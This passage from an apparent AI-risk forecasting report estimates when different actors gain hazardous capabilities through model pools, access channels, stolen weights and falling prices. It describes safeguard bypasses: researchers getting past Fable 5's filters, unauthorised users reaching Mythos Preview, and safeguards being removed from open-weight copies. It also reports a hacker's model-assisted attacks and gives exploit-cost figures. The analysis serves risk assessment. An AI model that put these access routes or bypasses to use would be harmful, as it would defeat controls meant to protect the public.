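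Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, measured oracle gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points among eight small open-weight models. The best method recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Some of the gap may not have been recoverable, because three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice. If eight models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 90% of questions. The oracle scored 91.3% on one of these benchmarks, so lucky guesses could account for much of its lead. On the fourth benchmark, which required worked answers to mathematics problems, the gap was 20 points and the best method recovered 1.5.

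A simple table did much better in a study of newer models. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models from mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The questions covered seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran each question twice per model and counted it as solved only if the model was right both times. Claude Opus 5 solved the most, with 245. At least one model solved 274, so choosing better among the models could recover up to 29 more. A fixed table assigning one model to each task type recovered 21 of the 29. Choosing separately for each language recovered two more, leaving six.

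Lee built the table and scored it on the same 294 questions, so 21 is an optimistic figure. Each task type came from a single dataset, so the table may reflect quirks of those datasets. On the second run, 5.37% of the individual results changed, even though Lee chose settings meant to make the output repeatable. Five different models came first across ten reasonable ways of scoring the results, never by more than 2.72 percentage points, so the best single model, against which every gain is measured, was uncertain.

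These results are compatible because a chooser can learn that one model is better at programming and another at following instructions, but gains little more by studying the individual question. Seven of the eight questions that Lee's task-type table failed to recover were programming tasks. A forecaster can estimate how much such a table would help a misuser by choosing a model for each type of task on one set of questions and scoring those choices on another.

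Adding models to the pool raises the oracle's score more than it raises a real chooser's accuracy. In *OrchSLM* (2026), which tested combinations of seven small models, the oracle score kept rising as the pool grew, but actual accuracy usually peaked with three or four models. Additional models sometimes gave correct answers that the others had missed, but they also gave the same wrong answers as each other, which made the correct ones harder to pick out. A composite frontier calculated from every model on the market will therefore overstate what most actors can do.

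### When success is easy to check

The methods that Lu and colleagues tested mostly choose before any model has attempted the task. Trial and error can do better, by an amount that depends on how reliably the actor can check results. Suppose three models succeed on a subtask with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, independently of one another. The actor tries them in that order and stops at the first result that passes a check. The check always passes a good result, and passes a bad one with probability f. The chance of ending up with a good result is

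0.4 + 0.6(1 − f) × 0.3 + 0.6(1 − f) × 0.7(1 − f) × 0.2

| Chance that a bad result passes (f) | Chance of a good final result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

With a useless check, the actor does no better than with the best single model. Oracle selection also gives 0.40 here, because the same model is always the best choice. An actor with a reliable check can therefore do better than oracle selection, but this takes more attempts. The advantage is smaller when the models share weaknesses.

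Much software work is close to the top row, and much laboratory work is closer to the bottom. An experiment can take weeks, and it may fail because of poor technique even when the model's advice was right, so the actor may learn little about which model to trust from a failure. In such work, a pool is worth roughly what the actor can gain by picking a good model beforehand.

Many tasks fall in between, because someone can check the results but has to use judgement. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for faults in a scientific benchmark. Together they found 20 of 24 known faults, against 13 for the best single model. They also produced 272 findings that matched no known fault, which the researchers had to sort through by hand. On the science questions in *OrchSLM*, the pool often contained a correct answer that the selection methods could not identify.

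### Pools on hazardous tasks

Most of these studies used ordinary benchmarks. The clearest measurement from a hazardous field concerns cyberattacks, where success is easy to check. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each task, the model had to use the flaw to run unauthorised code and prove it had done so by retrieving a hidden value it could not otherwise reach. The two strongest models led on different targets.

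| Target | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 71 |
| Browser engine | 185 | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 22 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 120 |

Using GPT-5.5 for tasks that target the kernel (the core of the operating system) and Mythos Preview for all others would have solved 167 tasks. Running both models on every task would have solved 186, because they had only 91 successes in common. Five other models added four more, for a total of 190. The whole pool therefore solved 21% more tasks than its best member. Choosing a model by type of target would have captured less than a third of that gain, but an attacker who can test each exploit could get nearly all of it.

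These figures come from one attempt per task with a two-hour limit, so Mythos Preview might have solved some of the 33 additional tasks on a second try. In longer runs, it was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Adding six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pool's total to 239. Wang and colleagues also counted a success only when the model used the intended flaw, though an attacker would not care which flaw worked. If every retrieval of the hidden value is counted, Mythos Preview had 226 successes and GPT-5.5 had 210, a much smaller lead for the best model. The researchers tested the models with safeguards off, under programmes for approved security work. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

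*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a smaller test. Four agent systems together solved 17 of 33 security challenges, while the two best solved 15 each.

In each of the larger tests, two models provided most of the benefit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 accounted for 186 of the 190 exploits, and Astra and Gemini 4 Argon accounted for 137 of the 142 robot tasks that any model completed. A forecaster who tracked the leading two or three developers would have captured most of the pool's advantage on either test. But the robot pair was the best of 45 possible pairs, and the researchers identified it after seeing the results.

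In biology, the closest evidence shows how well people perform with a pool of models, but not what a perfect choice among those models would have achieved. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for biosecurity-relevant tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices using only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%, and access to the models raised this to over 17%.

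Yet the novices often did worse than a single model alone. On a molecular biology test they scored 25.3%, against 49.2% for the model. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, they scored 42.2% against 60.5%. They did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. For novices like these, even the best single model's score would often overstate what they could do with the whole pool. But results were better when novices deferred more to the models, so they could close part of the gap by relying more on one strong model.

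## Which models novices, criminal groups and states can reach

Forecasting when someone will have a dangerous capability requires knowing which models that person can use. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could use several leading models because the researchers supplied them. The gains measured on ExploitGym also depended on special access. One of the two leading models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to organisations it had chosen, so a criminal who read the results could not have repeated them.

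### What belongs in an accessible set

A model can enter an actor's accessible set (the models that the actor can use at the time) through five channels: a public service, a download, a programme for vetted users, a place inside the laboratory that built it, or theft. Each channel has its own conditions, and the actor needs to satisfy those of only one. For actor a at date d:

model m is in the set if, for at least one channel c, m is available through c at d and a meets all of c's conditions

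frontier(a,d) = max over accessible pairs (m,c) of score(m,c)

crossing date of a = first d at which frontier(a,d) ≥ threshold

The score depends on both the model and how an actor gets access to it, because a developer can sell a model to the public with strict safeguards and give selected customers the same model with looser ones. An actor's skill also affects how much of the score they achieve in practice, but a forecaster can account for skill separately.

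### Public services

Most people use AI through a subscription or an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests to a model. They need an account, a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, a policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 lets Anthropic ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for government identification and biometric data. The policy does not say when Anthropic will ask, and it excludes business subscriptions. Identity checks also do little to stop someone from using another person's account.

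Governments can restrict access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted users. The order applied inside and outside the United States and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that public access resumed the next day.

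The set of models an actor can use can therefore shrink, but losing one lowers the best capability available to them only to that of the next best model they can still use. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its withdrawn model added little, but if the result is right, the suspension did not reduce an actor's ability to find those flaws.

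Public services also refuse or redirect some dangerous requests, but their safeguards vary between developers and sometimes fail. A forecaster can score a public model with its safeguards on and treat its score without them as an upper limit.

### Downloadable weights

Downloading an open-weight model requires no approval, and the main obstacles to running one are hardware and the skill to set the model up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes running a large one in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded its parameters from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. To save memory, CAISI used a version that stores each parameter less precisely. It checked that this had not significantly reduced performance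 by reproducing Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks.

Renting servers removes the need to own such chips, and a hosting company that runs the model and sells access to it can also remove the need for technical skill. But a hosted model may behave differently from a private copy. CAISI avoided hosted versions because this could have changed its results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. A host can also keep records and ban customers. Smaller models need neither a host nor a data centre. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop in November.

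People with a private copy of an open-weight model can train it further. They can also get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But they give up some capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI had turned off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards for this test, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was probably smaller for ordinary users.

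### Programmes for vetted users

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer restricting a model because of what it could do. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access for defensive use to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

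On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet security requirements first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the total at more than 200 companies and governments, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place. OpenAI was similarly vetting security researchers before giving them its more permissive models.

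Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first widespread release from that class. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passed some types of request, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to the weaker Opus 4.8.

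Fable 5's release on 9 June therefore gave the public a Mythos-class model for general programming, but for writing exploits it offered roughly what Opus 4.8 already did, as long as the filters worked. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench. If the threshold were 50%, Anthropic's partners would have passed it in April with Mythos Preview, but the public would not have passed it in June with Fable 5. A forecaster who gave Fable 5 the score of its unrestricted counterpart would have dated the public's crossing too early.

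The version of a model matters too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some early tests of Mythos Preview used a weaker internal checkpoint, about level with GPT-5.5, rather than the version partners received in April. The April version was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, so scores from the early checkpoint would understate what the partners could do.

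Many people, including outsiders, can reach a model that is restricted to 50 organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. They reportedly guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had used the model continuously since gaining access, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

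Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, but did not confirm the access itself. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. If Bloomberg's account is right, the unauthorized users had the same crossing date as the official partners for any threshold that Mythos Preview met. But they could only connect to the model on someone else's computers, and the owner could cut that connection.

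Vetted access has since become more routine. In October 2026 Anthropic moved to three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
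| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations, after a review involving the US government | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos models. An individual applying for the first tier must provide a photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. These checks will deter people who do not want to give their names, but an applicant with a clean record and a plausible job could pass them whatever their intentions. Anthropic retains most members' data to watch for misuse and can withdraw access at any time.

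Restricting one company's model delays wider access but doesn't prevent it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

### Models inside the laboratory

Every developer can use its own models before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement, and so did many of its partners. The developer's own government may also get access before release. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised designated US government bodies expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The access is meant for testing the models and their safeguards, but a forecast for that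 government should still count a model as available from the date this access begins.

A developer may also keep a model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a company kept its strongest models for internal use only, those models would keep improving while its public ones did not. A forecast based on public releases would then be a poor guide to what an insider, or someone who stole the models, could use.

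### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it much as they would an open-weight model. They need servers, but the developer can't monitor their use or cut off their access. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts potential attackers into five tiers of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each.

| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget |
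|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise and the backing of a state | A year | Up to $10 million |
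| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and the backing of a state | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights lists 38 methods that could contribute to a theft, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. Experts judged that eight of them were probably feasible for OC4 or OC5 attackers but not for those in lower tiers. The experts agreed more about what the weaker tiers could do than about what states could do, and they were generally worried about insiders.

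States can also try many times, so theft can be likely overall even if each attempt has a low chance of success. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation had a 2% chance of obtaining a model's weights. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts on one company would not be independent, because they would meet the same defences.

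A forecaster may not learn of a theft in time to account for it. RAND's 2024 report notes that most advanced hacking operations go undiscovered for years, and that many of the security experts interviewed for it knew of state attacks that had never become public. A forecast of which models a state can reach therefore needs to include a probability of theft, even when none has been reported.

### Which models offenders have used

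Much of the evidence about real offenders comes from the companies that ban them. The cases OpenAI and Anthropic have described mostly involved ordinary commercial models, and some of the people OpenAI banned used several.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who used two ordinary commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS reconstructed the attacks from his working files on a computer he had hacked. He showed little skill. His instructions were often vague, and Claude supplied much of the structure and technical work. The two models flagged only ten of his requests in more than 1,000 sessions.

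Both models dated from late 2025 and were among the best the public could buy at the start of 2026. The hacker had no special access. He used models from two companies, but this does not show that the two together worked better than either would have alone. Uren thinks that by June 2026 the hacker could have automated as much of the work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own machine. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but it fits CAISI's finding that open-weight models were only months behind.

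These sources each cover only part of the activity. A developer can observe its own service but not what a banned customer does elsewhere, and someone who runs an open-weight model privately may never appear in any company's records. OALABS could study its hacker because he carelessly edited his résumé on the same hacked computer. Skilled groups, states and open-weight models are probably under-represented. The reports establish that some offenders use leading public models and that some use several, but not what share of offenders do either. A model's absence from the reports is weak evidence that nobody is misusing it.

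### Three profiles

The UK AI Security Institute grades its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Epoch AI lists the four levels as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience, and an expert has more than ten years. The same labels can describe the people who use the models.

The novice is a technical non-expert or an apprentice, with resources like those of RAND's OC1. Novices can use public services, open-weight models that a company hosts, and small models on a home computer. Running a large model privately is usually too difficult or expensive for them, but skill is a weaker barrier than it was because models can increasingly explain how to do it. AI can also greatly improve what a novice achieves. The institute found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for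 recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI group would have. This result is for writing a protocol, which is easier than carrying it out.

The organised criminal group consists of practitioners, perhaps with an expert or two, and corresponds to OC3. It can use everything the novice can, and it can also rent or buy servers, run large open-weight models without a company monitoring their use, and train them further for a particular job. It might reach a restricted model through a corrupt employee or a stolen login, as the Mythos Preview incident suggests. Stealing the weights of a leading model would be much harder, but RAND includes insiders in OC3, which is a reason not to rule it out.

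The state has experts and corresponds to OC4 or OC5. It can do everything the criminal group can, at larger scale, and can try to steal weights. It may also have its own models, but only if it or a domestic company it can call on has the researchers, chips and data to train them. A state without these depends on open-weight models and theft, so its accessible set may look more like a rich criminal group's. The developer's home government, unlike other states, can ask for early access or restrict everyone else's access.

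| Channel | Novice | Organised criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Yes, with safeguards and possible identity checks | Yes, also through other people's accounts | Yes, through intermediaries if barred |
| Downloadable weights | Small models at home; large ones through a host | Large models on private servers, with further training | As for the criminal group, at larger scale |
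| Programmes for vetted users | Lowest tier at most, after an identity check | Through an insider, a front company or a stolen login | Openly if the developer accepts it; otherwise as for the criminal group |
| Models inside a laboratory | No | Only through an insider | Its own, if it can train them; the home government may also get early access |
| Stolen weights | No | Unlikely without an insider | Possible |

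### One threshold, several dates

Each actor can reach the same capability threshold on a different date. Suppose the threshold is a score of 70 on a test of some hazardous skill, and a developer finishes a model that scores 78 in January. In March, the developer gives vetted organisations access. In May, it sells the model to the public with filters that pass hazardous requests to an older model, which scores 60.

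In September, another company releases an open-weight model that scores 66. A skilled team can raise its score to 71 with a month of further training. A better open-weight model that scores 73 comes out in December, and hosting companies offer it immediately. A foreign state trains its own model, which reaches 70 in July. The state also tries to steal the first developer's weights. If it succeeds, it has the model running by March.

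| Actor | First model at or above 70 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The developer's new model | January |
| State, if the theft succeeds | The same model, stolen | March |
| State, if the theft fails | Its own model | July |
| Organised criminal group | The September open-weight model, after further training | October |
| Novice | The December open-weight model, through a host | December |

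A forecast that correctly predicts the developer will have the capability in January is nine months too early for the criminal group and eleven months too early for the novice. These dates are for the best single model, and some could be earlier if a different model were chosen for each subtask.

The later dates depend heavily on access controls. If someone finds and shares a reliable way past the public model's filters in May, the criminal group and the novice both cross the threshold that month. If a member of the criminal group works for one of the vetted organisations, the group could cross it in March, provided the access lasts long enough to finish the job.

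A forecaster can give each of these events a probability, but should not average the resulting dates. If the chance of theft is 30%, the state has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold in March and a 70% chance of crossing it in July. The average date is near the end of May, when the state would not cross in either case.

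## What a misuser can afford: prices, budgets and the cost-limited frontier

An actor who can use a model may still not be able to afford enough of it. In the last example, the novice crosses the threshold in December, when hosting companies begin to offer an open-weight model that scores 73. If each attempt at that level cost $5,000, most novices would have to wait for the price to fall, while a criminal group could start the same day. A forecast for a particular actor therefore has to account for the actor's budget as well as the models the actor can use.

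### Cost per token, per attempt and per success

Providers charge by the token and usually quote a price per million. That price is a poor guide to what a result costs, because some models write far more tokens than others and some fail more often. Multiplying the price by the number of tokens gives the cost of one attempt. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide this by the success rate:

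cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

An actor whose attempts each succeed one time in five will need five attempts on average, so a success costs five times as much as an attempt. Three invented models show how the order can change:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
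| Cedar | $0.50 | 4 million | $2 | 5% | $40 |
| Elm | $4 | 2 million | $8 | 40% | $20 |
| Oak | $10 | 3 million | $30 | 75% | $40 |

Cedar is the cheapest per token and per attempt, but a success with Cedar costs twice as much as one with Elm. The order changes again if results are expensive to check. If checking each one takes $20 worth of someone's time, the cost per success rises to $440 for Cedar, $70 for Elm and about $67 for Oak. Oak then has the lowest cost per success, even though its attempts are the most expensive.

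Erol and colleagues found similar reversals among models from 2024 and early 2025. On two-digit addition, a correct answer from the small Llama 3.1 8B cost about 1/400 as much as one from o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, small models lost this advantage. A correct answer cost $2.03 with o3-mini, another reasoning model, and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o mini had a lower price per token. These figures assume that the user can hire a human expert for any problem where that is cheaper. A misuser often can't, because the expert may refuse or call the police, so a model can be worth more to a misuser than a price comparison with an expert suggests.

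### The best result a budget can buy

The cost-limited frontier is the highest expected success that an actor can get for a budget B:

F(B) = max of P(success), over all plans that cost no more than B

A plan specifies which models to use, how many attempts to make with each, and how many tokens to allow per attempt. If the actor can recognise a success, and attempts succeed independently with probability p, then k attempts give a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the actor can't tell good results from bad ones, extra attempts add nothing, and the best plan is a single attempt with the best affordable model. With Cedar, Elm and Oak, and plans that use only one model, the frontier looks like this:

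| Budget | Actor can recognise success | Actor cannot |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | Cedar once: 5% | Cedar once: 5% |
| $8 | Elm once: 40% | Elm once: 40% |
| $30 | Elm three times: 78% | Oak once: 75% |
| $56 | Elm seven times: 97% | Oak once: 75% |

Above $30, more money helps only actors who can check results. In fields where checking is slow or unreliable, a rich actor gains little from many attempts and has to wait for a better model.

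The formula for repeated attempts is often too optimistic. A model that solves 5% of tasks on average might have a 5% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others. In the second case, retrying any of the other nineteen wastes money, and the cost per success is infinite. Real models are closer to the second case, since they mostly pass or fail a given task consistently. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate cost per success separately for each task before averaging.

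The token limit belongs in the plan because a larger one isn't always better. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* excluded answers that the limit cut off and still found that on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and test, a model answered correctly with a smaller limit but incorrectly with a larger one. Average scores rose with the limit, though, so an actor who can't tune it for each task will usually do best with the largest limit the budget permits.

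Figures from Fowler and colleagues trace a real frontier for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of long command-line tasks, at prices from January 2026:

| Plan | Average cost per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest choice of model for each task that matches the best single model overall | $0.25 | 41% |
| Best single model on every task | $2.61 | 41% |
| Most accurate model for each task | $1.28 | 49% |
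| All 21 models once each, with a perfect check | $12.29 | 57% |
| All 21 models ten times each, with a perfect check | $122.89 | 74% |

Across all 16 benchmarks, the pool matched the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost on average. The savings ranged from 59% on a set of agentic programming tasks to more than 99% on TruthfulQA, where nearly any model is good enough. But these savings require oracle selection, and real routers fall far short of that. The correction for lucky runs matters more for cost than for accuracy. Without it, the cost estimates were off by 37.5% on average.

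The last two plans also assume that checking is free. They cost more than necessary, because an actor could stop at the first success instead of running every model. Even so, the last 17 percentage points raise the cost per task tenfold. An attacker who will accept any victim can ignore these difficult cases and look for the lowest cost per success, but an attacker set on one well-defended target has to pay for them.

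### What cyberattack work costs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the costs of open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI reported the cost of running a long simulated attack to its 100-million-token limit, and the average cost per task on shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

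| Pair | 100-million-token run | Task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

When a model always solves a task, its cost per attempt is also its cost per success. On such tasks, Opus 4.6 cost about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro. These ratios cover only tasks that the cheaper model could already do reliably, so they don't show what it would cost on harder ones.

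One long simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a Claude model that is cheaper than Opus and came out seven months before V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually stops.

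The comparison uses the prices advertised by each model's developer. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different prices, and a misuser might too. Someone using a stolen account pays nothing until the owner notices.

A finished exploit costs more than a short task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The Decoder quotes a comparable estimate from Anthropic that a lone operator could turn a month's patches into exploits for "a few thousand dollars". Both figures are for flaws that someone had already found and fixed, and finding a new flaw could cost much more.

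### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

A misuser who can't afford a capability when it first appears may be able to a year later. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match a given test score, and fitted a trend over time. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and score, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 did better on those questions for $0.12.

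Those rates probably overstate what a misuser can expect now. The analysis covered April 2023 to March 2025, and its steepest falls came near the end, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last. It also left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this by measuring the full cost of running a benchmark. It found that, among models with the best score for their cost, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Costs fell fastest for the highest scores. On the science questions, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the top band and 1.7 for the lowest. A dangerous capability that only the newest models have may therefore become cheaper faster than the average suggests.

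Measurements that run into 2026 show even slower price declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price per token, at constant quality, fell 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost of completing a task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models that mattered most for this question. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that this cost has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023.

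The choice of rate has a large effect on a forecast. If a success costs V when the capability first appears, the actor has a budget of B, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is

log(V / B) / log(r)

For an actor who can afford only a tenth of the initial cost, the estimates imply the following:

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | Price per token of the cheapest model at a given score | 50 times | 7 months |
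| Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | Cost of completing tasks | 13 times | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times | 12 to 17 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token at constant quality, weighted by use | 3.4 times | 22 months |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality, across models on sale | 1.7 times | 4.5 years |

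The first three rows are closest to a misuser's position, because someone who wants one capability will look for the cheapest way to get it. The last two are price indices for the whole market, including many models a misuser would never choose. That explains only part of the difference, because prices still fell more slowly than in the earlier studies when Zhu looked at just the cheapest models at each level of capability. For a forecast made in late 2026, a factor of 3 to 13 is easier to defend than 50.

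The formula also assumes that prices fall smoothly, but they fall in steps. Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and almost all of the improvement comes from new models that offer more for the same money. Zhu found that two months, February and September 2025, accounted for half of the fall over a year and a half. New models in those months included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5. An actor slightly short of money may therefore wait many months, then be able to afford the capability as soon as someone releases a cheap model. Prices can also rise, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026, when its introductory offer ended.

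### Running models at home

A misuser can also buy consumer hardware once instead of paying for every token. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in practical ability may be longer, because developers tune small models to particular benchmarks more often than large ones.

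The delay may also be growing for the hardest work. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that one such card could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release. He called this prediction conservative. AISI judged GLM-5.2 similar on short cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026. If both are right, home users would reach that level nearly two years after Opus 4.6's release.

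Saving money is a weak reason for a misuser to buy the card. At AISI's figures, $2,500 would pay for about 2,100 long runs of V4-Pro. A home machine's advantage is privacy, but it is slow. At 50 tokens a second, a card would need more than two days to write 10 million tokens, so work that a data centre finishes overnight could take weeks at home.

### Wider access and higher capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs: an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of AI capability, and a performance effect, in which each person gets more capability for the same money. Because both happen at once, the biggest spenders can stay ahead even as everyone else gains the capability those spenders had earlier.

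The earlier table can show both. If all three models halve in price, one attempt with Elm costs $4 instead of $8, so someone with $4 can now afford an attempt, which has a 40% chance of success. Someone with $30 can make seven attempts instead of three, which raises their chance from 78% to 97%.

Pilz and colleagues describe three kinds of actor: large investors who advance the frontier, companies that spend heavily without trying to lead, and individuals or small groups with little money. As efficiency improves, these actors gain any given capability in that order. The paper concludes that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of the largest investors and then spread.

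The paper's model covers the cost of training, but most misusers never train a large model. As the paper acknowledges, people can avoid that expense by using someone else's service or downloading a model's parameters. The paper's reasoning also applies to the cost of use, but there the gap between rich and poor actors is much smaller. A state can spend a million times what a novice spends on training, yet both may pay the same price per token for the same public model.

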